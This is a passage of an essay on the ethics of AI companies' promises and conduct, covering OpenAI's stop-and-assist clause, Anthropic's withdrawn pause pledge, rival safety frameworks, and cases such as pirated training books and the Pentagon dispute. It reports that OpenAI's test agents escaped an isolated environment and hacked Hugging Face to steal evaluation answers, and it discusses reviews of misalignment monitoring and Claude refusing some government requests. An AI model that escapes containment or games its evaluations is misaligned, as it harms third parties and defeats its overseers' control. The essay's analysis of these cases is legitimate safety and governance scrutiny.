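Breaking a promise is worse when people have acted on it. Donors who gave to OpenAI before 2018 cannot have relied on the stop-and-assist clause, because the Charter did not exist yet, but staff who joined later may have. The investors of 2019 could hardly complain if OpenAI kept the clause, since they accepted in writing that the Charter came first. A rival has the most to gain from relying on the clause, because a careful laboratory in the lead could spend longer on safety if it trusted OpenAI not to overtake it, though no rival has publicly slowed down on that basis.

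The evidence that people relied on Anthropic's pledge is better. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay Mowshowitz published five weeks after the withdrawal, collects much of it. In it Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, says that the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the commitments had probably been used to dismiss critics and that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the claim about voluntary measures, saying that the company had meant its policy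 to make regulation more likely by showing that it worked.

Someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it, but nobody can do this on behalf of the public. OpenAI says in its Charter that its primary duty is to humanity, but humanity cannot consent to release it from a promise. Elected governments are the nearest substitute, and Anthropic gave them a small role in its 2023 policy, under which it would loosen its restrictions in an emergency only after consulting them.

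Anthropic also reserved the right to amend the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors. This right weakens the promise but leaves it some force. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a new safety level or adjusting a test, so a reader could reasonably infer that the central pledge would survive them. If the company could cancel the pledge whenever it liked, the pledge only described its intentions at the time.

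Changed circumstances excuse some broken promises, but English contract law sets a strict test. In 1956 the House of Lords ruled on the case of a building firm that had agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months. Labour was scarce, the work took 22 months, and the firm argued that the shortage had ended the contract and entitled it to more money. The judges held the firm to its price because the work, though slower and more expensive than expected, was still the work it had agreed to do. Breaking a promise can also be morally excusable when keeping it would hurt the person it was made to. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad, and his listeners agree that he should not. An AI company that wants to be excused from a promise to stop or pause can therefore argue that something happened which the promise was never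 meant to cover, or that keeping it would harm the public it was meant to protect.

### The wording of the stop-and-assist clause

The clause in OpenAI's Charter covers any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI "before we do". OpenAI says it will work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Almost every phrase leaves something for OpenAI itself to judge.

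- "Value-aligned" has no definition. It could mean that the rival shares OpenAI's mission, or that it shares OpenAI's views on how to release AI and who should control it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pass the first test on paper, and either could fail the second.
- "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, which is easier to have than a safe system.
- "Before we do" means that the rival has to be ahead of OpenAI as well as close to AGI.
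- "Typical" and "might be" turn the two-year test into an example. OpenAI could stop earlier, or decide that a case was not typical.

OpenAI could keep its promise to stop competing without anyone else's agreement, but it could keep its promise to assist only if the rival agreed to the help, which the rival might not want.

### Applying the clause in December 2026

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) found the two roughly level on its benchmark index, but Claude scored 17 points higher when Epoch graded their work on its own research tasks by hand. The companies released these models about a week apart, and rankings of released models reveal little about what either company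 has in its laboratory.

Anthropic also has a fair claim to be value-aligned and safety-conscious. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes accidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. A standard of caution high enough to exclude Anthropic for its accidents would probably exclude OpenAI too.

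The two-year condition is harder to apply. Let *q* be the chance that somebody builds AGI by December 2028, and *s* the chance that Anthropic is first if somebody does. On the natural reading, the condition holds if

*q* × *s* > 0.5

Forecasters disagree widely about *q*. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, is one forecast. All its authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. The Charter's definition of AGI is easier to meet, unless it includes manual labour, and the Charter's window is a year longer, so someone who accepts this forecast might set *q* at 80%. Anthropic would then need more than a 62.5% chance of being first, which is a lot to claim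 for a company that leads OpenAI only narrowly and also competes with Google.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The condition can't be met unless *q* exceeds 50%, so at 20% it fails however far ahead Anthropic is. Erdil was describing something harder to achieve than the Charter's AGI, though, so his *q* for the Charter's AGI might be higher.

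Under this formula, if OpenAI thinks that it and Anthropic are equally likely to be first, *s* is at most 50%, and the condition fails even if AGI is certain by 2028. The clause can therefore bind OpenAI only after its own leaders conclude that they are losing, which they have an incentive to put off. On a looser reading, the condition is met if a rival will probably have AGI within two years, whoever gets there first. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, Anthropic may already meet that test, and Google may too. But this reading gives little weight to the words "before we do", and it would require OpenAI to stop competing with several rivals that are still competing with each other.

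On the natural reading, the clause probably does not apply yet, though it could within months if one company pulled ahead. A court would struggle with wording this loose, but OpenAI still has a moral obligation to the public to make an honest attempt to apply the clause for its stated purpose, which was to avoid a race late in development that left no time for safety. At the least, the company must regularly check whether the condition holds and be able to explain its answer. OpenAI has published no such assessment.

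Honoring the clause could make disaster much less likely. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with hostile rivals can set its safety level no higher than its lead without losing the race. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90%. If the second-place team drops out and the third is 0.3 behind the leader, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to 70%. Any help from the team that dropped out would widen the lead further.

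There is also a serious argument against the clause. In the same Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and a project that absorbed its main competitor would have a great deal of power. Altman could also say of the clause what he said of the profit cap, that it suited a world with one dominant AGI effort. With many developers, helping one of them win might be worse than a close race. OpenAI could respectably ask for release from the promise on these grounds, but it would have to make the argument in public.

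### Whether the clause is still in force

OpenAI has made no such announcement. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not mention the clause. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This differs from the clause because "we expect" is a forecast rather than a promise, and because OpenAI could collaborate with other developers while still competing with them.

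OpenAI had not deleted the clause as of 16 August 2026, despite reports that it had. The whole passage was still on its Charter page almost four months after the new principles appeared. The conditions that regulators attached to the recapitalization also refer to the Charter, so OpenAI cannot easily treat it as a historical document. In April, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. By that standard, a principle that OpenAI has neither withdrawn nor explained away is still in force. But a company can let a promise fade without cancelling it. When a chief executive sets out his company's principles and leaves out the most demanding one, staff and investors have little reason to plan for it.

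### Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge was far more precise. Its first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels required stricter security and limits on use. The company committed to pausing training, delaying release, or both if it became able to build more powerful models before it could comply with the safety procedures for their level.

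Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a margin of a further sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model set off the warning and the security required for the next level was not ready, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it at once, and senior executives would consider deleting it.

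This policy took competition into account. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' models being just as dangerous "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be so. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The only exception for rivals' behaviour was an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

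According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, the second version of the policy, in October 2024, widened the exception to apply whenever any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the ground that it would be adding little to the risk, as long as it admitted how large the overall risk was and pressed the US government to act.

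The pledge did affect Anthropic's conduct. The company says the pledge led it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched them on in May 2025, along with tighter security, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. That same month, though, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, saying the dangers in question did not warrant protection against them. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just as it had to meet the standard.

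### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

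This is no excuse by the standard of the building firm. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, discussed them in the policy, and wrote a narrow exception for them. A promise to pause alone has to hold even when rivals carry on. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, says that the company "misjudged what the environment would look like", having hoped for more progress on policy and cooperation, but the pledge was not conditional on that progress.

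Another reason was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". This would excuse Anthropic if it had promised only to achieve such security. But it had promised to pause if it couldn't, which is still possible, and that promise mattered more the less likely the safeguards were.

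The best reason for withdrawing the pledge is that a company which must pause once it declares a threshold crossed has an incentive not to declare it, as Williams and Freund explain. Anthropic faced this pressure by early 2026. On 10 February, two weeks before the withdrawal, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Without a required pause, a company should report unwelcome findings more candidly. An independent judge would have the same effect and would let the company keep the pledge, but Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews.

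The remaining argument, from Plato's weapon, is that a pause would harm the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors were advancing quickly. If he is right, the public would presumably release the company from its pledge. But Anthropic had a financial interest in not pausing, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public within the year, whereas the man in Plato's example has nothing to gain from keeping the weapon. Yudkowsky's argument about self-serving judgment therefore applies fully here. Anthropic could have put the case to an outside body and asked for release before it acted, and in its 2023 policy it had promised to consult governments even in an extreme emergency.

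### Breaking the pledge and making it

Several critics think Anthropic was right to abandon the pledge but still at fault for breaking it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given the company's aims. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but thinks that stopping merely because of the RSP would look like self-sabotage. He also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz holds a similar view and credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to act on it.

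Defenders reply that readers made too much of the word "commitment". Thomas points out that no version of the policy explained how strong its commitments were or how they fitted with the company's right to amend them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and joined Anthropic after it made the pledge, had long regarded the policy as something to revise. Other employees described it very differently. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He has since said he meant only that the policy made the conditions clear, not that they would never change.

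This defence only changes what Anthropic did wrong. If the pledge was firm, Anthropic broke it in 2026. If it was only a plan, Anthropic let a great many people believe otherwise for more than two years, while their belief helped it recruit staff and answer critics. Scanlon's theory also covers the second case, because it includes a duty to take care not to create false expectations that will leave people worse off. Thomas largely accepts this. He says that the company's tone and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 gave "a much more ironclad view" than was justified, that this was poor judgment, and that he was among those responsible.

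Announcing the change in advance was much better than breaking the pledge in secret, and it met Scanlon's weaker duty towards people who could still change their plans. But the announcement came too late for employees who had already given the company years of work, and for any official who had put off a law.

### The commitments that replaced the pledge

Anthropic retains some promises that depend on what its competitors do, in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026). The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

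| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches them |
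| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other rows. It is also the situation assumed in the argument from competition, and the one Anthropic says is likely. The company has promised to wait when its lead is large enough to allow it, or when everyone else is being careful. Where the evidence is unclear, neither promise applies. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short, but now begins with looser ones and will tighten them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

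The appendix still has some value, because a rival that wants Anthropic to slow down now knows what to offer. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report that justifies the decision.

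Anthropic has mainly replaced the pledge with public reporting. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must assess how dangerous its models are and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier company that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their initially poor opinion of version 3.0 improved mainly because of these reports, though they worry that the company is evaluating itself.

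In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to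 veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In April and again in July, Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold for automated research, saying that the threshold had proved hard to specify.

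These reviews are unusually frank, and Anthropic deserves credit for allowing them. They also show that the company gave up a rule from its 2023 policy. Under that rule, if an early warning came before the next level's safeguards were in place, Anthropic had to stop training while it investigated. Now the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy read the reviewers' doubts and decide what to do. Anthropic also decides whether a model counts as highly capable for the promises in Appendix A.

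Competition limits the new arrangement as well. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is sensible and arguably concerns safety, but it also means that the public can expect to learn less as the race gets closer.

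### Rivals' safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google have made their safeguards depend on other developers too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework stated more vaguely that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

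OpenAI's clause is the better of the two, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used it. Its weak point is the test of added risk. Once one dangerous system is available to the public, a second adds little risk and a third adds less, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small. The bandits in Glover's example reasoned the same way about the beans each of them took. The clause also requires OpenAI to stay "more protective" than the worst developer, so that developer determines how low the minimum standard is.

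Together, these clauses allow every company to follow a less careful one, but only Anthropic's promises to match its rivals' safeguards oblige a company to follow a more careful one. A race to the top needs many more promises like Anthropic's.

### The value of a promise that lapses under pressure

A promise can do some good even if the company would probably break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with no pledge would pause in 10% of the cases where it ought to, and that a pledge raises this to 30% because breaking it is embarrassing. The pledge is then useful, although the company breaks it more often than it keeps it. Now suppose that a law would have raised the figure to 70%, but legislators decided against one because the company had already made its pledge. Then the pledge did harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Thomas disagree mainly about which of these cases is closer to the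 truth about 2023. The record so far does not clearly favour either side. The laws in California, New York and the European Union that Anthropic says its policy helped to inform require developers to publish safety frameworks, which is much less than requiring them to pause.

Companies also slow down without having promised to. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after the misalignment incidents of 2026. A promise, however, is supposed to make a company stop before an accident, when the evidence is still ambiguous and stopping looks like an expensive mistake. Cotra adds that the science of measuring these risks is too immature for anyone to verify companies' safety claims cleanly, which makes it easy for a company to decide that its promise does not yet apply.

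A promise that lapses when rivals press ahead gives very little protection against a race, whatever else it achieves. It can give more only if someone outside the company has the power to decide when it applies and to block a release.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised unconditionally to take as long as safety requires, and he may well mean it. But his company withdrew much the same promise nine months earlier because of its competitors, and this time he made it without tests, thresholds or a procedure for stopping.

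## Means that may be wrong whatever they achieve

A company that had promised nothing could still wrong people in pursuing its mission. It might put strangers in danger, take their property, silence its critics, or help others do harm. Side constraints are meant to rule out acts like these, but real cases are rarely as clear as murder or fraud. Philosophers' accounts of imposed risk, complicity and "dirty hands" help with the unclear ones.

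### Risk without consent

A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient agreed to it. If driving required the consent of everyone on the road, nobody could drive, so any workable rule about risk needs a substitute for consent.

The American legal scholar George Fletcher proposed reciprocity in 1972. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so none of them can complain about ordinary driving. People living under a flight path pose no comparable danger to the airline, so even a careful airline owes them compensation if a plane falls on their house. In 2003 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

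AGI developers impose risks on others that nobody imposes on them. A farmer in Kenya, for example, does nothing to endanger OpenAI. Fletcher's and Nozick's views both imply that developers would owe compensation, which they could not pay after a catastrophe. Hansson's condition is easier to meet, because a company that really made AGI benefit all of humanity would be working to the farmer's advantage. But the condition also requires the system to be fair, and at present a small number of shareholders and employees stand to gain enormously while everyone shares the danger.

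### Complicity

A company can also share responsibility for wrongs that other people commit. The American philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown.

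People can take part in a wrong to different degrees. Catholic moral theology distinguishes formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, from material cooperation, in which the helper only supplies something useful. If a burglar happens to attend a locksmith's class, the locksmith cooperates materially at most, and a good enough reason can justify that. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin also consider how bad the wrong is, how much the help contributed to it, and how responsible the helper was for helping. A company that sells a general-purpose AI system will inevitably help some wrongdoers, so the useful question is how closely it is involved in what they do.

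### Dirty hands

The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1973 that an act can be the right thing to do and still leave the person who does it guilty. He imagined a decent politician who can win an election only by promising school-building contracts to a corrupt local boss. Walzer thought the politician might be right to make the deal, given what was at stake in the election, but should still feel guilty afterwards because he has done something wrong.

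Critics find this contradictory. They say that if the deal was the best choice available, the politician has nothing to feel guilty about, though feeling guilty may usefully keep politicians from making such deals lightly. Walzer answered that the politician really is guilty, because he has wronged somebody and the good he achieved went largely to other people. Walzer admired Albert Camus's play about Russian assassins who accept execution as punishment for a killing they think justified, but he admitted that no authority exists to set a comparable punishment for politicians.

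To have dirty hands, a company would have to admit the wrong, compensate the victims and try to avoid needing such a means again. It would also need to have had no way to achieve the same end without doing wrong. Companies can easily claim to have dirty hands without meeting these conditions, since expressing regret requires no sacrifice.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) explained that it ran the test without some of its usual safeguards, to see the models' full abilities, and in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI's account, without knowing who was responsible,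 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company had ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but later acknowledged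 more than 80 to investigators.

The two sides also differ over who first noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. The complaint alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The answer matters morally as well as legally, because a company that exposes strangers to a danger they know nothing about should at least be watching for it.

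OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports the steps he said OpenAI has taken since, including stronger safeguards and published technical reports. Similarly, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests. Anthropic defended such testing in a statement quoted by PBS, saying it happens before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

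That is a good reason to test dangerous abilities, but it doesn't justify letting the tests harm other people. Security firms routinely break into computer systems with the owners' permission, but Hugging Face had given none. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, and its models escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, so the isolation may have looked adequate beforehand. The alleged failure to notice the earlier warnings is harder to excuse. After the attack, OpenAI imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". If OpenAI could have had those controls earlier by working more slowly, its test did not meet the requirement of necessity.

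Ordinary morality is enough to judge the case. A chemical company whose experiment leaked into a neighbour's property would owe the neighbour an apology, compensation and a safer laboratory, even if the experiment might one day benefit humanity. Fletcher's point appears in the complaint's objection that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from such experiments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent and thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, but he could forgive only on his own company's behalf, and OpenAI's models had also used a few accounts on other services.

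OpenAI's mission is more relevant to what it disclosed. A company that wants AGI to benefit everyone has a reason to warn others about its losses of control even when no law requires it. If the attorney general's figures are right, the public learned of at most a third of them. OpenAI might answer that the rest were trivial, but outsiders can't judge that until they learn what happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has refused to give investigators detailed information about all of them.

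### Anthropic's pirated books

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and books are some of the best. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites. It later spent millions of dollars on printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Three authors sued on behalf of a large class of writers and publishers, and in June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on the main questions before trial.

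Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic used the books and how it got them. He held that training a model on books was fair use, the American legal exception that permits some copying without permission, because the model learned from the books to produce something different. He also held that scanning books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had argued that the purpose of training also made the downloads lawful, but Alsup doubted that any company could show it needed to pirate books it could have bought.

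Anthropic settled in September 2025, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not admit wrongdoing. If the case had gone to trial and the jury had found that Anthropic infringed deliberately, it would have faced damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, or about $360 million to $72 billion in total. The company said the settlement resolved old claims and that the court had approved its approach to training.

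Alsup's doubt is a legal version of the test of necessity, and Anthropic's later purchases of books make it hard to answer. A defender could reply that Anthropic was rich by the time it made them. At an assumed $15 a copy, seven million books would have cost $105 million, nearly all of the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first funding round in 2021. This is a small version of the argument from scale. But a company that couldn't afford seven million books could have bought fewer, relied on books that were out of copyright, or waited. Since Anthropic could have proceeded without wrongdoing, Walzer's account doesn't fit either, and the downloads were simply wrong.

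The mission has little to do with this verdict. Meta, whose mission said nothing about AGI, also used pirated books to train its models, and authors sued it for the same reasons. Another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but he attributed the result to the authors' poor arguments. He thought that training on books without permission would often be illegal, because models can flood the market with competing works. If he is right, buying the books was not enough, and a developer that means to benefit all of humanity must answer for training on them without permission as well as for how it got its copies.

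Another worry is the size of the settlement. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so it paid about 0.8% of its worth for a wrong committed when it was tiny. Compensation is part of what Walzer would ask for, but when the sum is this small next to the gain, a company may treat it as the price of taking its next shortcut.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth.

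Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He wrote that he was embarrassed because he had not known about the provision and should have. Vox then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take the shares back. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. Within days the company removed the provision from its standard papers, released most former employees from it, and apologised for not acting sooner.

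The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. The change at OpenAI seems to have been real, since Zoë Hitzig criticised the company publicly and at length when she resigned over advertising in 2026.

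Threatening to take back pay that people had already earned, and making them hide the threat, would have been wrong at an ordinary company too. But agreements not to criticise a former employer are common, and most people see little harm in a departing manager accepting one for extra pay. The same agreement is much worse at a laboratory that believes its product might endanger everyone, because former employees are among the few people who know whether its precautions are adequate, and the public can't agree to a risk that those employees aren't allowed to describe.

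Anthropic applied this reasoning to itself. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. He said that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones. Ordinary morality would have let Anthropic keep these milder clauses, so its mission ruled out something an ordinary company may do.

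### Anthropic's memo on Gulf investment

In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without some of it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wrote that a business could hardly run on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success".

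Anthropic had reportedly turned down Saudi money the year before. Amodei still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, which would give authoritarian governments physical control over the technology, but he distinguished this from letting them own a minority of the shares. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and answered that a company can consistently argue that nobody should do something and then, if that argument fails and everyone else does it, reluctantly do it too.

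This is the closest any of these companies has come to Walzer's politician, because Amodei described a real drawback to the deal and defended it anyway. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September. If it kept its shares, they would have been worth up to nine times as much on the day of the 2026 listing, before allowing for new shares issued in between. Anthropic's complicity is still fairly slight, because it doesn't share these governments' purposes, they were already rich, and its payments to them are a by-product of its growth.

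Investors can also gain influence over the company. Amodei recognised that the prospect of money in future rounds would give Gulf funds some soft power. He planned to take what Anthropic could get without making concessions, and to refuse if the funds asked for any. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the company being willing to turn down money it has just said it badly needs.

His justification depends entirely on the mission. An ordinary company would take the money with less hesitation, and the justification won't persuade anyone who rejects the argument from scale. It also has the weakness Yudkowsky warned about, because the company that would grow from the compromise was run by the people who judged it necessary.

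### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Seven months later, Amodei refused a demand from the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the American government's classified networks, where Claude helped with intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. Its contracts excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department demanded that Anthropic accept "any lawful use" and threatened to remove Claude, label the company a risk to its supply chain, or use emergency powers to force the change. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

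He gave different kinds of reasons for the two exclusions. He opposed mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, and noted that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life. He had no such objection to autonomous weapons, which he thought might prove critical to national defence, but he said that today's AI was too unreliable to control them and that Anthropic had offered to help improve it. Better technology would therefore remove his objection to the weapons, but not his objection to surveillance, which it would make more effective.

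The government carried out the first two threats. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that this cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

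Courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. On 27 August Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on one, finding that the government wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising it. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the decision. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

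The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. The judges noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

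The judges identified a real difficulty, since a commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it won't stop working in the middle of an operation, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. Amodei accepted much of this. He called choosing contractors the department's prerogative, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) he offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. Anthropic refused to take part in certain uses but did not try to stop the government from finding another supplier.

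In his February statement, Amodei appeals to conscience and democracy and doesn't cite Anthropic's mission. Even without such a mission, an arms manufacturer ought to refuse to sell a weapon it believes unreliable, and a telephone company can object to mass surveillance. Concern about complicity explains Anthropic's refusal better than its mission does, because Claude itself would have done the surveillance and targeting. Catholic moral theologians were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

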